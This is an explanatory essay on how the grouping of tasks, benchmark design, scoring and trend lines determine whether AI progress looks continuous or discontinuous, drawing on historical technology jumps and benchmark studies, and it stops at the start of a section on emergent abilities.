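# How the choice of task categories decides whether AI progress looks continuous or discontinuous

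## What continuous and discontinuous progress mean, and how a jump is measured

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is continuous when each new system performs about as well as one would predict from earlier systems, and discontinuous when a single system performs far better than that. Which description fits depends on both the technology and the measurement. The same models can appear to improve steadily or to leap, depending on the grouping of tasks, the scoring rule, the chart's scale and the models used to form the trend line. Both patterns can also occur at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of adding large numbers, where models improved sharply once users prompted them to work step by step, although overall AI performance was rising steadily.

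### Benchmarks, the frontier and trend lines

Researchers track AI progress mainly through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, so that models can be compared. *Humanity's Last Exam*, for instance, has 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge in mathematics, the natural sciences, engineering and the humanities, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a paper on AI in scientific discovery, reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored above 40 per cent.

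A benchmark can distinguish between models only within a certain range of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from both ends of that range. OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, even though GPT-2 was much better. The much later o1 and o3 would both score close to full marks on WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense. A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score near the maximum, and most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of publication. Trends in AI therefore tend to be short, which matters for extrapolating them.

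Researchers draw a trend by plotting scores against model release dates. They usually use only the frontier, which is the best score any model in the chosen group has reached by a given date. Ho and colleagues, for example, drew their line only through models that were the best available when they appeared. Extending the line gives an expected score for the next model, and arguments about continuity are about how far the actual score is from the expected one.

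### A jump, a new slope and plain speed

People use "discontinuity" for several shapes of progress that have different consequences. Suppose some measure of AI ability has been rising by 10 points a year and stands at 100 in year 0. The table shows the old trend and three other histories that also pass through 100 in year 0.

| Year | Old trend | Jump | Trend break | Fast but smooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
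| −2 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 30 |
| −1 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 65 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 135 | 120 | 135 |
| 2 | 120 | 145 | 140 | 170 |
| 3 | 130 | 155 | 160 | 205 |

With a jump, the measure gains 35 points in one year and then goes back to gaining 10 a year, so it stays 25 points above the old trend permanently. With a trend break, the yearly gain rises from 10 points to 20 and stays there. No single year stands out, but by year 3 the measure has overtaken the one that jumped. The fast but smooth measure has always gained 35 points a year. Its gain in year 1 is as large as the jump, but anyone who had watched the earlier years would have expected it.

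Statisticians in other fields separate a step from a change of slope with a method called segmented regression. *The performance of interrupted time series designs*, a study of learning losses from school closures during the COVID-19 pandemic, gives the usual form:

$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 T + \beta_2 X_t + \beta_3 T X_t + \epsilon_t$$

Here $T$ is time counted from the break, $X_t$ is 0 before the break and 1 after it, and $\epsilon_t$ is noise. The coefficient $\beta_1$ is the old slope, $\beta_2$ is the step, and $\beta_3$ is the change in slope. In the table, the jump has $\beta_2 = 25$ and $\beta_3 = 0$, while the trend break has $\beta_2 = 0$ and $\beta_3 = 10$. The method needs at least two measurements on each side of the break, because a slope cannot be estimated from one point. Someone who has seen only the 135 in year 1 cannot tell whether it came from a 25-point step or a new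 rate of 35 points a year. The same is true of the first surprising result from any new model.

AI progress has a fairly well-documented trend break. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, by the research group Epoch AI, finds that progress clearly accelerated on several measures around the time reasoning models arrived in 2024. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI warns that the speed-up may not extend far beyond programming and mathematics.

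Progress can be continuous and still be fast. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) gives the example of computer-generated faces. In 2014 generative adversarial networks produced poor black-and-white portraits, and by late 2018 they produced nearly photorealistic ones, but each paper along the way had made only minor improvements on the last and used more computing power. Software tasks are a more extreme case today. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold in a year. At that rate, a model with ten times the horizon of last year's best fits the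 existing trend. Progress can also speed up without large jumps. In August 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that year's doubling time at about 135 days, compared with about 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, and saw no very large jumps.

Many writers have called the continuous view of AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, "slow takeoff", which has added to the confusion. On LessWrong, Raemon objects in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* that a smooth takeoff may well take less calendar time than a sharp one, since AI would be speeding up AI development throughout, instead of only towards the end. *More on disambiguating “discontinuity”* (2020) treats clock time as a separate question from continuity. People may have no time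 to react to a smooth takeoff that is over quickly, and they may fail to notice a long, gradual one because they get used to each change as it comes.

### Sizing a jump in years

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has done the most to turn "discontinuity" into a number. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure well above what one would expect from extrapolating its past. The size is the number of years of past progress that the same improvement would have taken, less the time that actually went by:

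$$\text{size in years} = \frac{\text{new value} - \text{last value}}{\text{past gain per year}} - \text{years elapsed}$$

The jump in the table is 35 points, which equals 3.5 years of progress at 10 points a year. It took one year, so the measure is 2.5 years ahead of trend. AI Impacts gives a larger example. A measure that had been gaining two units a year stood at 600 units five years ago, and a new development takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress in five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. If past growth was exponential, the same calculation works on the logarithms of the measure's values.

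Under that formula, a hundred years' worth of progress all at once counts as no jump if it follows a hundred years of stagnation, because the elapsed time cancels the gain. AI Impacts also excludes measures that start from zero, since the first scooter of a new brand would otherwise represent infinitely many years of progress in scooters of that brand. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that its researchers accepted a faster growth rate as the new trend only after two surprising points in a row.

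The unit also has a drawback for AI, because it divides an advance by the past rate of progress. The same advance therefore looks larger if past progress was slow. If a percentage score has been rising 10 points a year, it can't jump by more than ten years, since the whole scale holds only ten years of progress. AI Impacts counted only jumps of ten years or more. That was a sensible cut-off for pyramids and steamships, but a much smaller jump could matter a great deal in a field whose measures double within months.

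### What the history of technology shows

AI Impacts began its search for historical jumps in 2015 and last revised the results substantially in 2020. Its researchers collected about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching for images of abrupt graphs. They then looked for measures with usable records, which left 38 trends in about 21 areas, and extended each trend as a straight line or an exponential. They called a jump "large" if it equalled at least a hundred years of progress on the extended trend. They also called it "robust" if a researcher judged that the new point clearly departed from a well-formed trend.

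According to the *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), ten events produced a large, robust jump on at least one interesting measure:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the first transatlantic telegraph cable
- the second transatlantic telegraph cable
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
- the Paris Gun, a German artillery piece of the First World War
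- nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental ballistic missile
- a ceramic superconductor known as YBa2Cu3O7

Katja Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) reports another 53 events that produced smaller or less robust jumps. Five were clear jumps of between ten and a hundred years, and the other 48 departed from trends so unclear that the departure was not obviously remarkable.

Of the 38 trends, 32 per cent contained at least one large, robust jump and 53 per cent contained a jump of some kind. AI Impacts offers these results as a loose upper bound on the base rate for technology in general, because the researchers went looking for jumps. Within the sample, the average trend had about a 0.1 per cent chance of a large, robust jump in any year, yet such jumps accounted for 14 per cent of all the progress.

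Grace also counted 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply at some point. In 14 of them, a change coincided with a jump, though she calls this a quick observation that needs checking. For example, the record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1987, YBa2Cu3O7 put the record 140 years ahead of that trend, and from about then it rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a jump is a reason to expect more fast progress afterwards.

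Neither of the two AI trends in the collection showed a large jump. Between 1984 and 2018, the rating of the best chess program never rose by ten years' worth of progress at once; the rise in 2007 was worth a bit over five years. AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012 and set off the deep-learning boom, was only a few years ahead of trend. But that trend was based on just two years of contest results, so it is weak evidence for or against a discontinuity.

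The count of ten includes any event that caused a large jump on "at least one interesting measure", so having more measures to check can raise the count. AI Impacts lists eight measures on which a new cotton gin might have shown progress, from cotton ginned per worker per day to the number of injuries. If each of the eight had an independent 5 per cent chance of showing a large jump, the chance that at least one would is $1 - 0.95^8$, or about 34 per cent. Real measures of one machine move together, so the true inflation is smaller, but it is always upward. Grace counted events instead of jumps because anyone can define arbitrarily many similar trends. Each invention therefore counts at most once, but one with many measures is still more likely to be counted.

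The kind of measure mattered too. Sixteen trends tracked what AI Impacts calls product features, which are desirable but not a product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship. These trends contained 73 of the 88 jumps. Six trends tracked something closer to a product's purpose, and none had a large jump. Grace cautions that features are easier to measure, which makes their jumps easier to find.

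### One technology, several measures

Nuclear weapons are the best-known case of a jump on one measure only. Over roughly a thousand years, chemical explosives went from about half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice its power, which is two doublings. Fat Man, an early atomic bomb, reached about 4,500 times the power of TNT, another eleven doublings. At 500 years per doubling, that is more than 5,000 years of progress. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses fuller data and arrives at about 7,000. There is no sign of a similar jump in cost-effectiveness, though the comparison is rough because the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. In 2014 dollars, the explosive force of a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 from TNT in 1920. From an atomic bomb in 1946, it cost $16,800 counting only the cost of building one more bomb, or $111,000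 with development costs spread over the nine bombs built by then. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that this is because people care a great deal about cost and so constantly look for small improvements in it.

The first transatlantic telegraph, in 1858, is an even closer parallel to the problem of task categories. For a message of 140 characters, it was about 2,085 years ahead of trend. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, and Grace calculates that a ship would have been faster for anything over about 1,400 words. Measuring progress by short messages would therefore show one of the largest jumps on record, while measuring it by long documents would show no progress.

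The size of a jump can depend on the comparison group, as tall structures show. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structure ever built, but 54 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structure standing at the time. Two New York skyscrapers of 1908 and 1909 were each more than 300 years ahead of the trend for buildings, but they were not a jump for structures in general because the Eiffel Tower already held that record.

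Some jumps come from a smooth trend that crosses a threshold. In 1919 the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic was about four times as fast as the fastest liner, a jump equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate. Airspeed records show no jump of even ten years until 1956. Aircraft had been getting faster steadily, but their speed could not shorten an ocean crossing until they could fly some 1,600 miles without stopping.

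With enough measures to choose from, someone can always find a smooth one after a jump, when it is too late to warn anybody. Some jumps can be foreseen, though. Grace points out that someone who had watched rocket speeds climb in the 1950s could have forecast the jump in how fast a weapon could cross the Atlantic, because a ballistic missile needs a certain speed to fly that far. The atomic bomb was harder to foresee, and its unremarkable cost was no help to a defender who cared about how much a single aircraft could destroy. Which measure deserves attention depends on the decision it will inform.

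For AI, a smooth trend gives developers and governments warning, and lets them fix problems in weaker systems before stronger ones arrive. A large jump can take away that time to prepare, and it may give whoever made it a lead that nobody else can close. So a person judging a claimed leap has several choices to examine:

- which tasks belong in the category
- whether the score counts only complete success or gives partial credit
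- what scale the chart uses, and what curve its author extends: the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a straight or exponential trend, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one
- whether to follow one benchmark or an index that combines many, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index
- which models form the trend line: dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew one chart of Anthropic's models with only the public ones, then with only the Opus family, and thought that a jump combined with a steeper slope fitted the data quite well

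## Deciding which tasks belong in one category

A task category is a set of tasks grouped under one label, such as "coding" or "research", and given a single score. Across successive models, the success rate on a single task often follows an S-shaped curve, staying near zero at first, then rising quickly and levelling off near 100%. The category's average jumps if all its tasks go through the quick rise together, but climbs steadily if they go through it at different times.

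### How averaging creates or hides a jump

Suppose a model's ability is a single number, $a$, that rises by one unit a year, and each task has a difficulty, $d$, on the same scale. The chance of success follows a logistic curve:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-4(a-d)}}$$

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. With half a unit less ability, it succeeds about 12 per cent of the time, and with half a unit more, about 88 per cent.

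Suppose a "bunched" category has five tasks of almost equal difficulty: 2.9, 2.95, 3.0, 3.05 and 3.1. A "spread" category has ten tasks, with difficulties from 0.5 to 5.0 in steps of 0.5. Each row of the table is one year after the row above.

| Ability | Bunched category | Spread category |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 6% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 25% |
| 2.5 | 12% | 45% |
| 3.5 | 88% | 65% |
| 4.5 | 100% | 85% |
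| 5.5 | 100% | 99% |

Both columns show the same models. The bunched category barely changes for two years, rises 12 points the next year, and then jumps 76 points the year after. That jump puts it about 5.3 years ahead of the trend set by the previous year's gain. The spread category gains 20 points in the year of the jump, the same as in the years before and after.

The rule behind this is simple. If $S$ is the category's score and $f(d)$ is the share of its tasks per unit of difficulty, then

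$$\frac{dS}{da} = \int 4\,p\,(1-p)\,f(d)\,\mathrm{d}d$$

The factor $4p(1-p)$ is close to zero except for tasks whose difficulty is near the model's ability, so the score rises at a rate roughly equal to the share of tasks at that level. The spread category has ten tasks over five units of difficulty. That is 20 per cent of its tasks per unit, so its score rises by roughly 20 points a year. As long as ability rises steadily, the shape of the curve depends almost entirely on the difficulty of the chosen tasks.

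A real leap in ability stands out only if the category's score can rise well beyond a normal year's gain. Suppose ability had risen by two units in one year, from 2.5 to 4.5. The spread category would have gained 40 points instead of 20, but the bunched category would have gained 88 instead of 76, because the smaller rise in ability would already have brought it close to its ceiling. A bunched category's score therefore leaps in either case, which makes it hard to tell a normal year from an extraordinary one.

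### What happens when someone adds harder tasks

Benchmark makers often add harder tasks once models do well on the old ones. Suppose they double the number of tasks in the spread category when ability reaches 3.5. They could add ten tasks that continue the series, with difficulties from 5.5 to 10, or ten tasks that all have a difficulty of 5.

| Ability | Original ten tasks | Plus ten from 5.5 to 10 | Plus ten at 5 |
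|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 65.0% | 32.5% | 32.6% |
| 4.5 | 84.8% | 42.5% | 48.4% |
| 5.5 | 98.6% | 52.5% | 93.3% |

The 3.5 model's score halves on the day of the change, although the model is the same. The category with the continued series then gains 10 points a year, half the old rate, which looks like a slowdown. The category with the bunched addition gains 16 points in one year and 45 in the next, which looks like an acceleration. Testing the older models on the new tasks removes the break where the old and new scores meet, but removing the change of slope requires someone to keep reporting the original ten tasks separately.

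Choosing tasks because current models fail them has a similar effect. BIG-Bench Hard, a widely used set of 23 tasks, was built this way. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) explains that the benchmark's makers started with more than 200 tasks and dropped every one on which the best reported model beat the average human rater. They also dropped tasks for practical reasons, such as having too few examples.

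Applying a filter like that to the spread category when ability is 2.5 leaves only the five tasks on which models succeed less than half the time. From ability 1.5 onwards, the yearly scores on those five are 0, 3, 30, 70 and 97 per cent. Scores on the full set of ten rose in almost a straight line, but scores on the hard half stay near zero at first and then rise steeply. Anyone building a new benchmark has good reason to leave out tasks that models can already do, so we should expect scores on a new benchmark to start flat and then rise steeply even when nothing unusual is happening.

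### From BIG-bench to later tests of predictability

The best-known early evidence came from BIG-bench, a 2022 benchmark. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, 450 researchers put together its 204 tasks. Performance on most of them improved smoothly and predictably as models got larger, but on others it stayed near zero for a while and then jumped.

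The BIG-bench team labelled tasks by "linearity" and "breakthroughness". *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) plotted 12 linear tasks and 6 breakthrough tasks as separate groups. The linear group improved gradually, while the breakthrough group improved very quickly once the models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, fell below 8. Sorting tasks this way is useful for studying what happens during a breakthrough. But a group of tasks chosen for their sudden rises will show a sudden rise, so the plot doesn't show how common such rises are.

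In the same year, researchers at Anthropic described the mixture of smooth totals and abrupt parts. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, pointed out that a model's general error in predicting text falls predictably as developers increase its size, data and computing power, while single abilities can appear suddenly. They compared this to weather, since seasonal averages are easier to predict than individual days. Their examples were:

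- **Three-digit addition.** Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) were right less than 1 per cent of the time. The 13-billion version was right 8 per cent of the time and the 175-billion version 80 per cent.
- **MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many school and university subjects.** Versions of DeepMind's Gopher below 6 billion parameters scored under 30 per cent, where guessing gives 25. The 280-billion version scored 60.
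- **Writing short programs.** The share of a Google model's programs that solved the problem rose from 6 to 13 per cent as the model roughly doubled in size, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase.

The MMLU result shows that scores can rise steeply even in a category that covers many subjects. A wide range of difficulty, rather than of subject, smooths a curve, and a test can cover law, medicine and history at much the same level. The gap in size between the models may also explain part of the steepness, since 280 billion parameters is nearly fifty times 6 billion.

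Later work found performance more predictable than the early examples had suggested. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) used results from 36 sizes of model and tried to predict the scores of the better ones from the rest. For total scores on BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU, predictions across a tenfold increase in computing were off by 6 percentage points on average. Single tasks were harder to predict. More than half had errors below 10 per cent, but some had much larger ones. The method also needs some progress to have happened already, because a curve that is still flat, like that of the bunched category at ability 1.5, gives little clue about when it will rise.

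Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, trained a small neural network on 56,143 BIG-bench results to predict missing ones. It explained 94 per cent of the variation on tasks that other researchers had called emergent, meaning near chance in small models and well above it in large ones, and 95 per cent on the rest. But its training data often included results that a forecaster usually lacks, in which other models, or the same model with a different number of worked examples, already performed well above chance on the same task. When Ye and colleagues withheld whole model families and tasks together, the variation explained fell from 95 to 86 per cent.

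More recent evidence is less consistent. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18, or 39 per cent, improved smoothly and predictably. Performance on the others either got worse with scale, rose and fell, fluctuated, showed no trend or improved suddenly. Small details of the set-up also mattered. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a set of common-sense questions, rose and fell in one group's experiments but improved smoothly in another's, and one difference between them was the number of answer choices. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes that choosing the scoring rule carefully removes some, but not all, of this irregularity.

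So the S-curves in the worked example are a simplification, but the averaging argument holds as long as different tasks change at different times, whatever the shape of each change.

### Smooth curves made of small steps

The same averaging goes on inside a single model as it trains. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that a network learns separate chunks of knowledge and skill, starting with those it needs most often. If the $k$-th most common skill comes up with a frequency proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, and each skill removes a fixed amount of error whenever it comes up, then the error left after $n$ skills is

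$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

This is a smooth power law made up of many steps, and it has the same shape researchers see when they plot error against model size. Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on toy data and found tentative support for it in large language models.

In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) trained a model to add three-digit numbers, then grouped individual examples whose error fell at the same time. This separated the examples by digit position. When they also split the error by the direction in which the model's parameters were moving, they found another group, made up of examples that required carrying a digit. The overall error curve did not show this breakthrough because the model learned different parts of addition at different times.

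English grammar gives a similar result. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) split the learning of subject-verb agreement into cases and found a sequence of breakthroughs, roughly in order of the distance between subject and verb. Whether the learning was sudden therefore depended on whether the category was agreement as a whole or only agreement across a short distance. The study covered one rule in one family of small models, so it can't show that all learning works this way.

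This makes it hard to call either the smooth total or the sudden step the true description of progress. A developer deciding how long to train a model needs the total. Someone worried about a particular dangerous ability needs to know about the step, which could be close even when the total is smooth.

### Ways to draw the boundaries

Most benchmarks group tasks by subject, such as mathematics, biology or law. This suits the people who use the results, since an accountant wants to know whether a model can do accounts. But mathematics ranges from adding small numbers to solving open research problems, so a mathematics score depends heavily on which part of that range the test covers.

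Grouping tasks by **answer format** puts multiple-choice questions in one category and summaries in another. Tasks in each category then share a scoring rule and often the same score for guessing, which makes their results easier to compare. Epoch AI's 2023 study also found that performance on multiple-choice tasks was among the hardest to predict, which is another reason to consider format. But two multiple-choice questions may have nothing else in common.

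Tasks from different subjects can be grouped by length, and unlike a percentage score, length has no built-in maximum. METR's time horizons are the main example. But length is only a rough guide to difficulty, since copying out a long table and designing an experiment can both take an afternoon.

**Checkability** separates tasks whose answers a computer can check quickly, such as code with tests, from tasks that need human judgement. This boundary is unusually relevant to forecasting because developers can train models by trial and error on checkable tasks, which is a reason to expect performance on them to improve together.

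Grouping tasks by **occupation** comes closest to answering the questions employers and economists have. An occupation usually mixes easy and hard tasks, so a model's average score across them tends to change smoothly over time. The average may still mislead an employer, because a model that can do 90 per cent of a job's tasks may not be able to do the whole job without help.

Another approach groups tasks by the abilities they demand. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* describes a method called ADeLe (AI Evaluation with Demand Levels), which profiles benchmarks and models on the same set of broad abilities. This is the most direct attempt to group tasks by what makes models succeed at them. It also allows predictions about tasks no model has tried. However, someone has to judge how much of each ability a task requires.

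The best way to group tasks depends on the purpose. For judging whether a model is ahead of trend, it matters whether scores on the tasks rise for the same reasons. If they don't, a trend line through their average is a poor guide to how the next model will score.

### How "coding" moved and "agentic" spread

The tasks in a category can also change while its name stays the same. "Coding" has changed this way at least twice. In the results that Ganguli and colleagues discussed, it meant writing a short program to solve a stated problem. SWE-bench, which later became a standard test, gives a model an existing software project and a real bug report, and checks whether the model's changes fix the bug. Kinniment and colleagues at METR now test models on software work that would take a skilled person a day or more.

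Writing a short function mostly takes knowledge of the language and the algorithm. Repairing a project also requires finding the right place to change among many files without breaking anything else. Work that lasts a day requires planning, testing and recovering from mistakes, often with nobody to ask. Someone who says models learned to code years ago and someone who says they learned only recently can both be right, because they may mean different tasks.

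Changing the tasks in a category affects its trend, as the tables above show. Two charts titled "AI coding ability" can show different trends if one switches from short functions to whole projects and the other doesn't. In the first, the score drops at the switch, then rises steeply over the next few models as they solve tasks of similar difficulty. In the second, the score saturates.

"Agentic" has the opposite problem, because it gathers tasks from many subjects. It describes work where a model takes a series of actions and reacts to the results, such as operating a computer. Fixing a bug in a software project is therefore a coding task by subject, but it is also agentic because of how the model does it. An improvement in agents can produce leaps in coding, office work and computer games at once, and a chart that reports these as separate categories will seem to show three independent leaps.

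The agentic category has some statistical support. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* removed the main pattern in benchmark scores and found that the strongest remaining pattern had large positive weights on tests of office work, computer use and the factory-building game Factorio. It had negative weights on two vision tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The pattern was only borderline significant, and the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. So "agentic" may be an ability in its own right, or it may partly reflect what Anthropic chose to work on.

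### Whether the labels match the data

One can test a label by looking at which scores rise and fall together across models. The usual tool is factor analysis, which psychologists developed to study human abilities. It assumes that

$$x = Lf + e$$

where $x$ is the list of a model's scores, $f$ is a much shorter list of hidden abilities (the factors), $L$ holds the "loadings", which say how strongly each score depends on each ability, and $e$ is error. The statistician looks for a small number of factors that reproduce the correlations among the scores.

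Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains that a category such as "mathematics" is justified only if scores on different mathematics benchmarks correlate with each other, and do so more strongly than with scores on, for example, geography benchmarks. If every benchmark is equally correlated with every other, the data give no reason to treat mathematical ability as separate, even if the models can solve mathematical problems.

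Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) did the first such analysis of language models in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, using 29 models and 27 tasks from HELM, a large benchmark suite. They found three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Together, these explained 82 per cent of the variation in scores. The statistical fit was poor, as they had expected with so few models, but a second method gave much the same factors.

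HELM's own labels only partly matched these factors. Of the eight tasks labelled "question answering", the second method grouped two with the reasoning tasks and six with the comprehension tasks. It also grouped a test for social bias with reasoning. Burnell and colleagues suggested that a model has to work out the answer to such questions instead of relying on a stored association.

They also found that instruction tuning, extra training to make a model follow requests, correlated with higher reasoning scores (0.44) and lower language-modelling scores (−0.50). A new training method can therefore raise scores in one category and lower them in another. Averaging the two categories may hide both changes.

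A larger analysis, *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), tested 60 models on 44 tasks and found a finer division, with eight factors. GPQA and TriviaQA are both question-answering tests, but GPQA, which covers graduate-level science, fell under advanced reasoning, while TriviaQA fell under understanding long documents. Meanwhile, a test of whether two news sentences mean the same thing shared a factor with a test on legal contracts. The number of factors depended on the tasks included and on statistical rules for when to stop adding factors, and Maimon and colleagues don't claim that eight is correct.

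Other studies found far fewer. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 well-known benchmarks and found a single factor that explained 75 per cent of the variation. The main component in Epoch AI's data explained about half. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* used more than 1,500 models but only six benchmarks, and found three linked abilities, running from general problem-solving through following instructions to mathematics.

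Categories may still matter even when studies find a single large factor in test scores, meaning that a model that is good at one thing tends to be good at everything. Kearns points out that these studies compare small models with very large ones, and larger models do better on nearly all tests, so the factor may largely reflect size. When Kearns built a statistical model that accounted for size separately, the dominant factor disappeared, and the remaining abilities predicted scores on unseen tests better than a method based on scaling laws.

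Correlation also can't show whether two categories have curves of the same shape. Across the six models in the first table, the bunched and spread scores correlate at about 0.93. Factor analysis would group them together, although one jumps and the other rises in a straight line. A strong general factor means that good models are good at most things, but it doesn't show whether they became good gradually.

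Epoch AI's post offers two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance everywhere, so a real leap should appear across unrelated categories. In a "contingent" world, developers improve many abilities through separate work, and scores rise together because customers want models that can do everything. A leap in one category would then be weak evidence of leaps in others. Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. A better test would be an unusual benchmark that no developer had trained for, but finding one is difficult because outsiders don't know what the training data contain.

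### A published scheme with ten categories

Some researchers borrow their categories from the study of people instead of inventing new ones for AI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes its ten categories from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built up from a century of test results, and gives each category 10 per cent of the total score.

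| Category | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

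The total score more than doubled in two years. The reasoning score rose from zero to 70% of full marks, while the scores for memory storage and speed did not change. Two models are too few to establish a trend, so none of these gains counts as a jump in the technical sense. But they show how much a headline depends on which row its writer picks.

The scheme still involved choices. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces its ten categories to a list of sixteen broad human abilities, from which Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch. They wanted to measure the mind, not its sensors or limbs. They also left out specialised skills of economic value, so their score isn't meant to predict automation.

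*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory but uses five domains and gives half the total weight to sensorimotor ability, meaning perception and movement. The other four domains share the remaining half, so a language model with perfect marks in all four but no body would score 50 per cent. A 20-point gain in fluid reasoning would add 2.5 points to the total, while the same gain in sensorimotor ability would add 10, so the leaps under this scheme would come from robotics.

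The method of averaging matters too. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the score with averages that penalise weak categories to different degrees. One of these, the geometric mean, multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both get zero on it because each has a zero for memory storage, so it shows none of the two years of progress between them. If a later model matched GPT-5 in everything else and earned a tenth of the marks for memory storage, the ordinary average would rise from 57 to 58 per cent and the geometric mean from 0 to 49 per cent.

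Human categories may also not suit machines. Kearns recounts that in 2024 Ilić and Gignac tried to sort the scores of 591 language models into abilities from the same human theory and could not get an acceptable fit. Reading and writing merged with specialist knowledge, and a general factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variation. This weakens any assumption that each category will have its own steady trend, though human categories are still the natural choice for comparing AI with a well-educated adult.

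### Whether any advance has one proper category

One objection to this is that no advance has a single proper task by which to judge it. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, predicted text about as well as the trend from earlier models implied, given how much more computing power OpenAI had used. It could still have been far ahead of trend in writing code or in common-sense reasoning. If any of those abilities would matter a great deal to the world, then choosing text prediction as the test decides the argument in favour of continuity. The choice of tasks can also favour discontinuity, because checking more abilities makes it easier to find a leap, as it did with the inventions that AI Impacts studied.

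The natural safeguard is to fix the categories before the next model appears. Borrowing them from an existing theory helps. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that someone who takes a list of domains from psychology cannot revise it to suit a verdict. But the same paper points out that people still choose how to adapt human tests to machines, what weights to use and how to average the scores, so a developer or critic who wants to be believed has to fix and publish those choices too. For a coding category, that means naming the actual tasks, because the word "coding" leaves room to replace short functions with day-long projects later.

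Fixing categories in advance prevents people from choosing a convenient one afterwards, but it can't ensure that the list includes the categories that will matter. Ganguli and colleagues stressed that people can give language models almost any input, so some areas of competence may stay unknown until somebody tests for them. A leap in such an area would fall outside every list drawn up beforehand, and ignoring it for that reason would be foolish. It is reasonable to report the leap as a discovery, test older models on the same tasks to see whether they were already improving, and then freeze the list for judging the next model.

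## Choosing a score: when a pass mark creates a jump and when the jump is real

After choosing tasks, an evaluator must decide how to score the answers. A threshold score marks each answer as pass or fail. Exact match, for instance, gives no credit for 9,734 if the right answer is 9,724. A continuous score gives credit by degree, for example based on the probability the model assigned to the right answer. The same models' results can jump under a threshold score but improve smoothly under a continuous one. Since 2022, researchers have argued about whether jumps in language models' measured performance come from the models or from the scoring.

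### The case for emergent abilities

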